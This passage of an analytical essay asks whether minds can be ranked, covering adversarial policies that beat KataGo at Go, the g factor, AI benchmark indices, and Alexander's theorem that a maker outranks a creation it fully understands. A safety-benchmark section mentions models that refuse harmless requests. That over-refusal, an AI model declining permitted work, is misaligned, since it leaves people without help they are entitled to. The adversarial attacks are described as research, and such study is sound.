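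The method also gives strange results for agents with complementary strengths. Suppose that A does better in environments whose first observation is an even number and B does better in all the others. A team could wait for the first observation and then act as whichever agent does better in that kind of environment. The team would dominate both members, but Alexander proves that it ties with one of them. If the environments with an even first observation are the winning bloc, results in the others don't count, so the team ties with A. A ranking that gives no credit for combining two minds' strengths is a poor guide to which mind is smarter, even if it is perfectly consistent.

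### Cycles in Go and other games

Cycles also occur among real players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Programs like KataGo learn mainly by playing against themselves. The researchers instead trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, which let it find that program's particular weaknesses. While planning its moves, the adversary could use KataGo's neural network to predict the replies, but it could not see the network's weights.

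Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing in such positions, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

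They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training took. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. With 4,096 steps of search per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million steps, which take more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

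Yet both adversaries lose to human amateurs. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals and amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. He then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

Later defences have reduced the weakness but not removed it. In December 2022, KataGo's developers added a small share of training games that start from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after more training it won 47% of games against a defended version that used 4,096 steps of search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

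The first defence was KataGo's own, which by then included many more positions. A new ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version with 65,536 steps of search, and a quite different attack won 91% against a slightly earlier version with less search. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training a defender and training an attacker. The last defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games against it when the defender used 512 steps of search. The third defence was a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too. People can easily learn to defend against all the ring attacks, despite the differences between them.

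This rules out ranking Go players by who beats whom. We could still rank them by their average results against a wide range of opponents, and KataGo would come out far above the adversary. But that ranking would depend on which opponents we chose, just as a ranking across tasks depends on how we weight them. If KataGo had built the adversary, the creation would have beaten its maker without being better at Go in any ordinary sense.

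In other games, cycles seem to be more common at some levels of skill than at others. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) compare the strategies for a game to a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents how many strategies of about that strength beat each other in cycles. They expect few cycles among the strongest strategies or among the weakest, and a great many in between.

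"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Each strategy begins by placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes its identification number. Once both players know both numbers, they look up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle through every number. No human would play like this, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary players encounter such cycles.

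To study more normal play, Czarnecki and colleagues also examined nine real games. For most of them, they created about 1,000 search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose, and compared every pair. They then found the mixture of programs that no other program could beat on average, set those programs aside as a group, and repeated this with the rest. Larger groups indicate more cycles, and the groups were largest at middling strength. But in Blotto, a theoretical game in which players divide troops among battlefields, the groups keep growing as strength increases.

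Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used over a billion records of human games and found a similar shape. Cycles were most common at ratings around 1300 to 1700, where most players are, and were rarer at higher ratings.

Chess ratings can't show such cycles. The Elo system estimates the probability that A beats B as 1/(1 + e^(−k(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the players' ratings and k is a positive constant. The higher-rated player is always the favourite, so the ratings produce a total preorder even if the results contain cycles.

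The attacks on KataGo don't fit the spinning top well, because they create a cycle that includes one of the strongest players. But the adversary is weak, so the players in this cycle differ in strength. Czarnecki and colleagues mostly tested programs that differed in how far they searched, and such a sample is unlikely to include a program trained to beat one particular opponent. Their results are good evidence that strong players of the usual kind are easier to rank than mid-level ones, but not that a strong player is safe from every weaker one.

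### Whether one mind can surpass every human

A partial order can still place one mind above all humans. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP) replying to Kelly's essay, gives an example from baseball. A centre fielder needs many skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major league centre fielder is far better than the writer at all of them, and so is better at the position.

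One mind can be better than others at every task even if minds can't all be ranked in a single order. Suppose one person scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in writing, and another scores 60 in mathematics and 65 in writing. Neither person scores higher than the other in both subjects, but a machine that scores 95 in mathematics and 80 in writing scores higher than both people in both. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't require a single order of minds either.

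But dominating all of humanity is harder than dominating any one person, because the machine has to at least match the best human at each task. In the example, it needs at least 90 in mathematics and 65 in writing, and neither person has both scores. If a machine had a 99% chance of matching the human record at each of 100 independent tasks, it would have about a 37% chance of matching all 100 records.

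A reader commenting on the post asked whether we know which skills intelligence requires and can measure them fairly objectively, as we can for a centre fielder. This matters because whether a machine dominates humans can depend on how finely we divide the tasks. KataGo surpasses everyone if we count Go as a single task and score it by results against human players using ordinary strategies. But if we treat each opponent as a separate task, KataGo doesn't dominate even an amateur, because the amateur beats the adversary and KataGo usually loses to it.

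Kelly could take this as support for his prediction that no single entity will do everything better than people, but the prediction is weak because one exception is enough to confirm it. By the same standard, humans are not smarter than squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where the acorns are. Kelly might accept this, since he rejects a ladder of intelligence for animals too. Still, people can cut down the squirrels' forest, and the squirrels' better memory doesn't help them prevent it. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" avoids the problem by allowing a few exceptions.

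Princeton CITP expects machines with many separate abilities to surpass people in one ability after another, so there would be no single moment at which they became smarter. The same could be true of a creation and its maker. In a chain of creation, however, the ability to build minds matters most, because a creation that is better than its maker at everything else may be unable to build a successor as good as itself.

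## Whether test results show one underlying ability

Every task we add makes it harder for one mind to dominate another, but how much harder depends on how strongly results on different tasks are correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and so do AI models. Psychologists summarize these correlations with a general factor, called g. The correlations are well established, but they don't support treating g as the amount of intelligence inside each mind, which would put all minds on a single scale.

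### Extracting a general factor

Suppose many people take three tests, one each of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles. We convert the scores on each test to standard units, so that the average is 0 and the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ, is 1. The three tests then have a total variance of 3. Suppose also that each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1.

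Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. This sum is the first component. The three tests are interchangeable here, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3. The variance of the sum is then one third of the total of the entries in the correlation table. The table has three 1s, one for each test with itself, and six 0.5s, so the total is 6 and the variance is 2. The first component therefore accounts for two thirds of the total variance of 3, and the other two components account for one sixth each.

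The first component's share of the variance depends on the number of tests as well as on their correlations. If the three tests were uncorrelated, the first component would still account for a third. With ten tests that all correlate at 0.5, it would account for 55%.

The percentage of variance explained also depends on the method. Factor analysis separates the variance that tests share from the variance peculiar to each one. In the example, a single factor explains half of each test's variance, which is 50% of the total variance but 100% of the shared variance. Researchers could honestly report 67%, 50% or 100% for the same data.

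Even when the first component explains a high share of the variance, people can rank in different orders on different tests. Suppose Ana scores 1.5 in vocabulary, 0.2 in arithmetic and 1.0 on the puzzles, while Ben scores 0.5, 1.2 and 0.4. Ana ranks higher on the first component because her scores add up to 2.7 and his to 2.1, but Ben is better at arithmetic. If the scores follow bell curves, any two of these tests will rank two randomly chosen people in opposite orders a third of the time. One person scores higher on all three tests in only half of pairs, so the other half are incomparable under dominance.

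The calculation uses only differences between people, so it can't be done with one person's results. If everyone improved at arithmetic by the same amount, the correlations would stay the same, and so would g's share of the variance. Ana's g score is a weighted sum of her test results, with weights that come from how other people's results vary. In a different population, the same answers could give her a different score. So g describes a population, and finding it doesn't show that any one mind contains a corresponding quantity.

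### Why human test scores correlate

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that scores on mental tests correlate positively without exception, and later work has confirmed the pattern many times. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, date his full theory of g to 1927. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, and the g scores from different sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95. This agreement suggests that g is not just a product of one particular choice of tests, but psychologists still disagree about what causes it. Each of the three main explanations can produce exactly the correlations of 0.5 in the example.

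Spearman proposed that test scores correlate because one stable trait, general intelligence, contributes to all of them. If half the variance in each score comes from this trait and half from abilities that matter only for that test, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between many small mental processes could explain the correlations instead. Suppose there are 75 independent processes in three groups of 25. Vocabulary uses groups A and B, arithmetic uses B and C, and the puzzles use A and C. Each test depends on 50 processes and shares 25 of them with each of the others, so every pair correlates at 25/50, or 0.5, even though no process contributes to all three tests.

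Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities help each other grow, an idea called mutualism. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that they adapted equations ecologists use for populations of species. Each ability grows partly by itself and partly because others have grown, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason. Suppose there are three abilities, and each stops growing when it reaches its own limit plus 0.2 times the combined level of the other two. If two people differ only in their vocabulary limit, by 9 points, the person with the higher limit ends up 10 points higher in vocabulary and 2.5 points higher in each of the other abilities. If the three limits are uncorrelated across people and vary equally, each pair of abilities correlates at 0.5. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* notes that the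 influences between abilities can also be weak, indirect or one-way.

So test results from a single occasion may not be enough to show which explanation is right, but repeated tests can help. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), by Rogier Kievit and colleagues, reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who began with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this, and it fitted the changes better than a single growing g did. Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8 (*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, 2019). They also simulated similar data sets in which a rival theory was true, and their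 method could almost always detect that it was. This is good evidence that vocabulary and reasoning help each other to develop, but a common cause could also be at work, and the studies covered only these two abilities.

If Spearman is right, anyone trying to build a better mind could improve every result by improving one trait. In the version of Thomson's theory above, improving the processes in group A would help with vocabulary and puzzles but not with arithmetic.

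Spearman also reported that correlations are weaker among more able people, a pattern that psychologists call his law of diminishing returns. It would mean that a single ranking works least well for the most able people. Psychologists dispute whether the pattern comes from minds or from tests. If a test is too easy for the most able people, their scores bunch near the maximum, and careless slips account for more of the remaining differences. This weakens the correlations even if g matters as much for able people as for anyone else. A test that is too hard for the least able people weakens the correlations among them instead, so the pattern can depend on how difficult the tests are.

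### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI combines AI models' results on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is difficult because models from different years have often taken different tests. Old benchmarks become so easy that they no longer separate new models, and nobody runs old models on the new benchmarks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this with a method similar to item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions together. Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as if it were one question. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

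σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a positive number that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The Elo formula for chess has the same form, with an opponent's rating in place of D.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a hard one has a difficulty of 3, with α equal to 2 for both. Model X has taken only the easy benchmark and scored 88%, which implies a capability of 2. Model Y has taken only the hard one and scored 50%, which implies a capability of 3. Y therefore ranks higher despite its lower score. X and Y have no benchmark in common, so the comparison relies on other models that have taken both benchmarks. For example, a model that scores 98% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one is evidence that their difficulties differ by 2.

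Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving α. Epoch AI's published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Celsius temperatures, a score of 150 does not mean 50% more capability than a score of 100.

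Epoch treats differences between scores on its index as meaningful, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On any benchmark, both rises multiply the expected ratio of right to wrong answers by the same factor. But this follows from the chosen formula, and a different curve would space the same models differently. The index can therefore define "much smarter", but only relative to that formula.

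The formula also assumes a single order. A model with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark, so the index cannot represent two models with complementary strengths, or a person who beats a model at visual puzzles but loses to it on a science exam. Such differences can appear only as prediction errors.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture what a model can do, but the errors are fairly small. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variance on average. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch warns that a highly specialized model may get a low index despite being very capable in its field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering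 and cybersecurity.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to the same kind of data to look for patterns beyond the single number. The first component explained about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive. The second gave positive weight to multi-step agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Compared with random data of the same shape, the second component was only "borderline significant".

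Principal components have to be independent of each other, so if all the weights in the first component are positive, every later component must have some negative ones. The negative weights therefore do not mean that skill at agentic tasks harms mathematical ability. A high score on the second component means that a model is better at agentic tasks, and worse at mathematics and vision, than expected from its general level. It could still be better at all three than a model with a low score.

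### One factor or several in AI models

Several analyses from 2026 also found one dominant factor. Krakauer collected published scores for major models released by the end of 2025. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from 6 July 2026 and counted the same model at different reasoning settings as different configurations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) drew on data from Artificial Analysis, which runs that leaderboard. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined only cybersecurity tests.

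| Analysis | Sample | Method | Share of the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal components | 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Principal components | 79.4% of total variance |
| Zhu | The same | Factor analysis with three factors | 74.5% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% of total variance |
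| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 models, 23 cybersecurity tasks | Principal components | 95.25% of total variance |

These shares are larger than the usual 40–60% for people, but they aren't strictly comparable with that range or with each other. The highest share comes from the narrowest set of tests, where one would expect the results to agree. Reported shares differ even for the same older analysis, Ilić and Gignac's (2024) study of 591 models on 12 tests. Krakauer gives the share of its general factor as 66%, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, give it as 85%.

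Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu cites a 2023 study that found three factors in 29 language models and a 2026 study that found eight in 60 models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to tests that don't cover enough aspects of intelligence. The number also depends on the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors. Zhu's rule keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data would produce, and only one factor passed.

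Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead tried to predict benchmark scores. They assembled a table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled, and hid some of the known scores. Their predictions of the hidden scores were most accurate with two factors. All 133 benchmarks had similar, positive weights on the dominant factor. The other factor separated benchmarks for long documents and coding from those for competition mathematics and web search, and it did not rank models by strength. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on it than GPT-5.5, a much newer and stronger model.

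With two factors, a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks were enough to predict its other scores with a typical error of about four percentage points. An error of that size can still put two similar models in the wrong order.

A single factor passes the usual statistical test in Zhu's data, and it seems to capture most of what distinguishes the models, though probably not all of it. Zhu took the four of the twelve benchmarks that involved professional work or tool use, and predicted the scores on each from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would readily explain. It disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods were less accurate overall.

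Benchmarks that correlate strongly still rank many pairs of models differently. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. If the scores follow bell curves, two benchmarks with that correlation would rank about 23% of model pairs in opposite orders.

The order of the best models is also uncertain. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three factors to models' answers on individual questions from six benchmarks, then calculated the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. On each factor, the ranges for the top five models all included first place and often covered dozens or even hundreds of places. This uncertainty differs from incomparability, because the models may have a definite order on each factor that more questions would reveal.

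### Training compute, release date and choice of benchmarks

This factor might merely separate old models from new ones. Suppose models from four successive years average 20, 40, 60 and 80 on each of two tests. Within each year, scores on the two tests are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 points. If we pool equal numbers of models from each year, the tests correlate at 0.95, even though a model's score on one test doesn't help predict how it compares with other models from its year on the second test.

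Release dates account for part of the correlation in real data. In Zhu's sample, they explained about half of the variance in the dominant factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, that factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This fall of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24.1 points. Krakauer made a similar correction, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between his five benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71.

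Size and training compute have a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a leaderboard of openly available models and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for the expected effect of size. Zhu used release dates because many developers don't publish the size of their newer models. Among the 58 configurations with known training compute, adjusting for compute as well as date did not reduce the general factor further.

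So the objection explains part of the general factor but not all of it. It also matters less for ranking models than for explaining their scores. A new model that beats an old one on every benchmark ranks above it on those benchmarks, whether because of more computing or better ideas. The correction matters more for models released at about the same time, because a general trend can't determine their order. The same would be true of a maker and a mind of similar strength that it builds quickly.

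Krakauer argues that models have recently become more specialized. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the following six months. The models in each group were released close together, so the general trend can't explain the difference. But with only seven models in each group, a single unusual one could change the result considerably. No second component in his data was larger than chance would produce.

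Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, which he took as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without trade-offs. When five tests count about equally towards the first component, each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own general level on one test must be below it on another. The remaining correlations then average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

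The choice of benchmarks is harder to correct for than the release date. Benchmarks become popular because developers care about them, and developers then train their models to do well on them. Different tests can give different results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors rather than one. Models that did well on two benchmarks about refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on one that penalizes refusing harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refuses nearly everything would do well on the first two and badly on the third. This shows that correlations between tests of AI models need not be positive. It doesn't show that different kinds of problem-solving conflict, because how readily a model refuses reflects its inclinations as much as its abilities.

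The correlations also don't explain why models improve at so many things together. Epoch's post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" world with a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one separately. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. The post finds Claude's uneven profile slightly more consistent with the contingent world, since heavy investment in agentic coding didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesizes that language models' abilities vary together because all the models first learn to predict internet text, which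 is closer to the deep world.

Better evidence could come from training a model on one kind of task and testing it on a very different kind that its developers had not prepared it for. If the deep account is right, the model should improve on the second kind too. If the contingent account is right instead, a mind could still build one that surpassed it at everything, but it would have to work on each ability separately.

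### Ability profiles

A profile keeps the scores for different abilities separate. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) count an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as broad and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which places g at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. They test models in ten domains, each worth up to 10 percentage points of the total score.

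| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains and better in seven, so at this level of detail we can rank it above GPT-4 without deciding how much each domain should count. Unlike the total, the domain scores also show that neither model could store new long-term memories.

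*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the total because a high score in one domain can make up for a complete lack of ability in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) describes a system that scores 90% for speed and nothing for long-term memory. Its speed earns it 9 points, but it may not be generally intelligent if it can't remember anything between sessions. Multiplying the domain scores instead of adding them would go to the other extreme and give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero. The profile itself avoids these objections to the total.

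It is less clear that the ten domains are the right ones for machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a test that measures an ability well in people may not measure the same ability in an AI system. The boundaries between domains may differ too, because psychologists drew them from correlations across a human population. After subtracting the first component, Krakauer found that models' scores in school arithmetic correlated with their scores in coding, while competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science questions. A theory of human abilities would more naturally group the two kinds of mathematics together. Nineteen models are too few to establish a different set of abilities for machines, but enough to cast doubt on whether the human set applies to them unchanged.

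A profile based on an educated adult's abilities is also of limited use for comparing minds that far surpass us. The total cannot exceed 100%, so two systems that fully met the standard in every domain would tie, however much they differed beyond it. Epoch's index has no upper limit, so it could still rank them if someone could write tests hard enough to tell them apart.

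## The proof that a maker outranks a creation it fully understands

Naming large ordinals is a test with no maximum score, because every ordinal has a larger one. Alexander uses this test to rank idealized agents. He proves that a truthful maker ranks above its truthful creation if the maker knows the creation's code and knows that the creation is truthful. His agents are much simpler than real AI systems. Each one sits in an empty room, with nothing to observe and no rewards to earn, and lists the facts it knows for eternity.

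### Naming ordinals with programs

The value of one of Alexander's programs is the smallest ordinal greater than the values of all the programs it prints. The program "End" has the value 0, "Print('End')" has the value 1, and each further Print instruction adds 1. A loop that starts with "End" and keeps adding Print instructions, printing the result each time, has the value ω. Starting the loop with the program for ω instead gives ω·2, and starting it with the program for ω·2 gives ω·3.

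Changing the loop's starting text is repetitive too, so a longer program can automate it. This program prints the programs for ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on, and its value is ω·ω, or ω². The same method works at higher levels.

| Ordinals that already have programs | Value of a program that prints all those programs |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, … | ω |
| ω, ω·2, ω·3, … | ω² |
| ω, ω², ω³, … | ω^ω |
| ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), … | ε₀ |

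The last of these, ε₀ (epsilon-nought), is the smallest ordinal α for which ω^α equals α. There are programs for ordinals far beyond it.

Getting from ω+2 to ω+3 takes no thought, since it only adds another Print instruction, but Alexander argues that getting from one row of the table to the next takes pattern-finding, creativity and the ability to generalize. He reasons in his 2020 paper that an agent that names an ordinal with certain techniques can already name somewhat larger ones by repeating those techniques. It has to invent a new technique to get beyond every agent that has the same ones. He conjectures that each such invention requires strictly greater intelligence than the ones before it, and suggests that neuroscientists might one day look for signs of this by observing people's brains while they write the programs.

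No agent can finish the task. If a program printed every program that has an ordinal value, and printed nothing else, it would have an ordinal value too. It would therefore have to print itself, so its value would have to be greater than itself.

### Ordinal intelligence

An agent's ordinal intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than the value of every program that the agent knows to have an ordinal value. If those values are the numbers 0 to 9, its ordinal intelligence is 10. If they are all the finite numbers and no others, its ordinal intelligence is ω. Writing a program without knowing that it has an ordinal value doesn't count, because some programs, such as one that prints itself, have none.

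Alexander makes strong assumptions about what his agents know. They know every logical truth, and if they know A and know that A implies B, they know B. Everything they know is true, and for each agent, some program could list everything it knows. These assumptions imply that every agent has a definite score and that some program has that score as its value.

It is less clear that the score measures intelligence. Alexander doesn't claim that it is the one true measure, and he allows that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. He argues that an agent with general intelligence should be able to attempt any well-defined task, including this one. He also suggests explaining ordinals to the agents first, because some very intelligent people have never heard of them.

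A bigger problem is that the score depends on what an agent knows, not on how it found out. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent knows that ε₀ is an ordinal because a mathematics professor it trusts said so. If the agent has a program for ε₀, it scores above ε₀ without having found any patterns. Another agent that worked out everything below ε₀ unaided, but got no further, would score lower. Chollet's complaint about tests that ignore how a system acquired its skills applies here too.

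An agent can also score higher than another without knowing everything the other knows. The score puts all of Alexander's agents in a single order, apart from ties, but only because it counts just one kind of knowledge.

### Why the maker ranks higher

One agent totally endorses another if it knows the other's code and knows that everything the other knows is true. If a maker totally endorses its creation, the maker ranks higher. The proof has five steps.

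1. From the creation's code, the maker works out a program P. It prints exactly the programs that the creation would list if someone told it to spend eternity naming ordinals.
2. The maker knows that the creation is truthful, so it knows that every program P prints has an ordinal value.
3. A program has an ordinal value whenever all the programs it prints have one. The maker knows this rule, so it knows that P has an ordinal value.
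4. P's value is the smallest ordinal greater than the values of all the programs on the creation's list. This is the creation's ordinal intelligence.
5. The maker's ordinal intelligence is greater than the value of every program that it knows to have one. P is such a program, so the maker's ordinal intelligence is greater than the creation's.

For example, suppose that the creation can name every finite number and nothing larger, so that its ordinal intelligence is ω. P prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its value is ω. Since the maker knows that P has an ordinal value, its own ordinal intelligence is at least ω+1. The proof guarantees a lead of only one step, so it doesn't show that the maker is much smarter than its creation, even by this measure.

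| Assumption | What the proof needs it for |
|---|---|
| The creation is truthful | Every program on its list really has an ordinal value |
| The maker is truthful | It is right about the creation's code |
| The maker knows the creation's code | It can write P |
| The maker knows that the creation is truthful | It can conclude that P has an ordinal value |
| Knowledge is closed under deduction | The maker draws the conclusions in steps 2 and 3 |
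| Time is unlimited | The creation can complete an infinite list |
| Some program could list everything the creation knows | P exists |

The rule in step 3 is the only fact about ordinals that the maker has to know. It doesn't need to know what ordinals are or that it is itself truthful. The proof also requires less than total endorsement, because all the maker needs to know about the creation is how to list its ordinals with a program and that this list contains no mistakes.

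Alexander argues that the theorem holds even if simulating the creation would take far more computation than its maker can manage, because the maker never has to run P. It could write a general program that simulates any agent in the empty room, paste in the creation's code, and then only reason about the resulting program. In the same way, we can know that a program for doubling whole numbers will never print an odd one without running it. This argument is correct as a defence of the theorem. For a real maker, though, reasoning about a very large program can also take a lot of computation, which the theorem leaves out by assuming that knowledge is closed under deduction.

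Choosing a design at random doesn't help the creation rank higher. Suppose the maker uses random numbers to choose among a thousand designs and doesn't know which one it has built. If the maker knows that its creation is truthful, it must know that all thousand designs are truthful, because otherwise it couldn't rule out having built an untruthful one. By the theorem, the maker then ranks above all thousand. But if it thinks even one design might be untruthful, it doesn't know that its creation is truthful, and the theorem doesn't apply, even if the chance of having built that design is only one in a thousand.

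The creation may also learn things after its maker has finished it, for example by reading a textbook that teaches it how to name ε₀. Alexander points out that it can have made only finitely many observations by any given moment, so someone could tell the maker all of them before comparing the two. The theorem would then apply again, as long as the maker still knew that the creation was truthful. This reply is less convincing because it changes the maker. If nobody tells the maker about the textbook, the creation may well overtake it.

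The theorem also applies to self-improvement. If an agent rewrites its own code, we can treat the old version as the maker and the new version as the creation. An agent that knows the new version's code and truthfulness in advance will therefore have a lower ordinal intelligence after the change.

### What the maker may still be worse at

Alexander uses the theorem to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion. He argues that a system that designs another presumably knows the other's code and, if it wants its creation to be highly intelligent, will design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods. He also quotes Kurt Gödel's remark that a creator necessarily knows all the properties of its creatures. If so, the designer totally endorses what it designs and outranks it. Alexander concludes only that an explosion is not inevitable.

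The argument doesn't justify its step from wanting a truthful creation to knowing that one has built it. The theorem allows a maker to build a truthful creation that outranks it, but a maker that knows such a creation's code can't know that the creation is truthful. A maker can therefore get around the theorem by building something it can't fully verify, or by sharing the work with another maker and not seeing all the code.

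The theorem also doesn't account for speed. Time is unlimited, so an agent that needs a century to name ω² gets the same score as one that needs a second, provided they know the same ordinals. Alexander accepts that a creation may be too fast for its maker ever to simulate, and that it may do better in environments where time matters. It may also be better at solving practical problems. He compares a line of such creations to the hydra game studied by the mathematicians Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris. The hydra seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads, but it always dies eventually if the player keeps cutting. Similarly, each generation might look more capable than the last while its mathematical knowledge shrinks.

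Suppose a creation beats its maker at every task with a time limit but can't name ordinals as large as its maker can. If naming ordinals counts as a task, neither dominates the other. Most people would probably call the creation smarter, because few tasks outside mathematics depend on how large an ordinal one could name given unlimited time.

### Why endorsement cannot continue forever

Alexander's other main result is that there is no endless sequence of agents in which each totally endorses the next. Each agent in such a sequence would have a higher ordinal intelligence than the next, so their scores would form an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible because the ordinals are well-founded. A finite chain of total endorsement can still be extremely long.

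The proof uses ordinal intelligence, but the result itself doesn't mention intelligence, so someone who thinks that naming ordinals has nothing to do with being intelligent must still accept it. Similarly, we can count the remaining players to prove that a knockout tournament ends, whether or not the count measures anything interesting about them.

The result also rules out circles of endorsement. If two agents totally endorsed each other, alternating between them would give an endless sequence, which the result forbids. So two minds can't both know each other's code and truthfulness, even if neither built the other.

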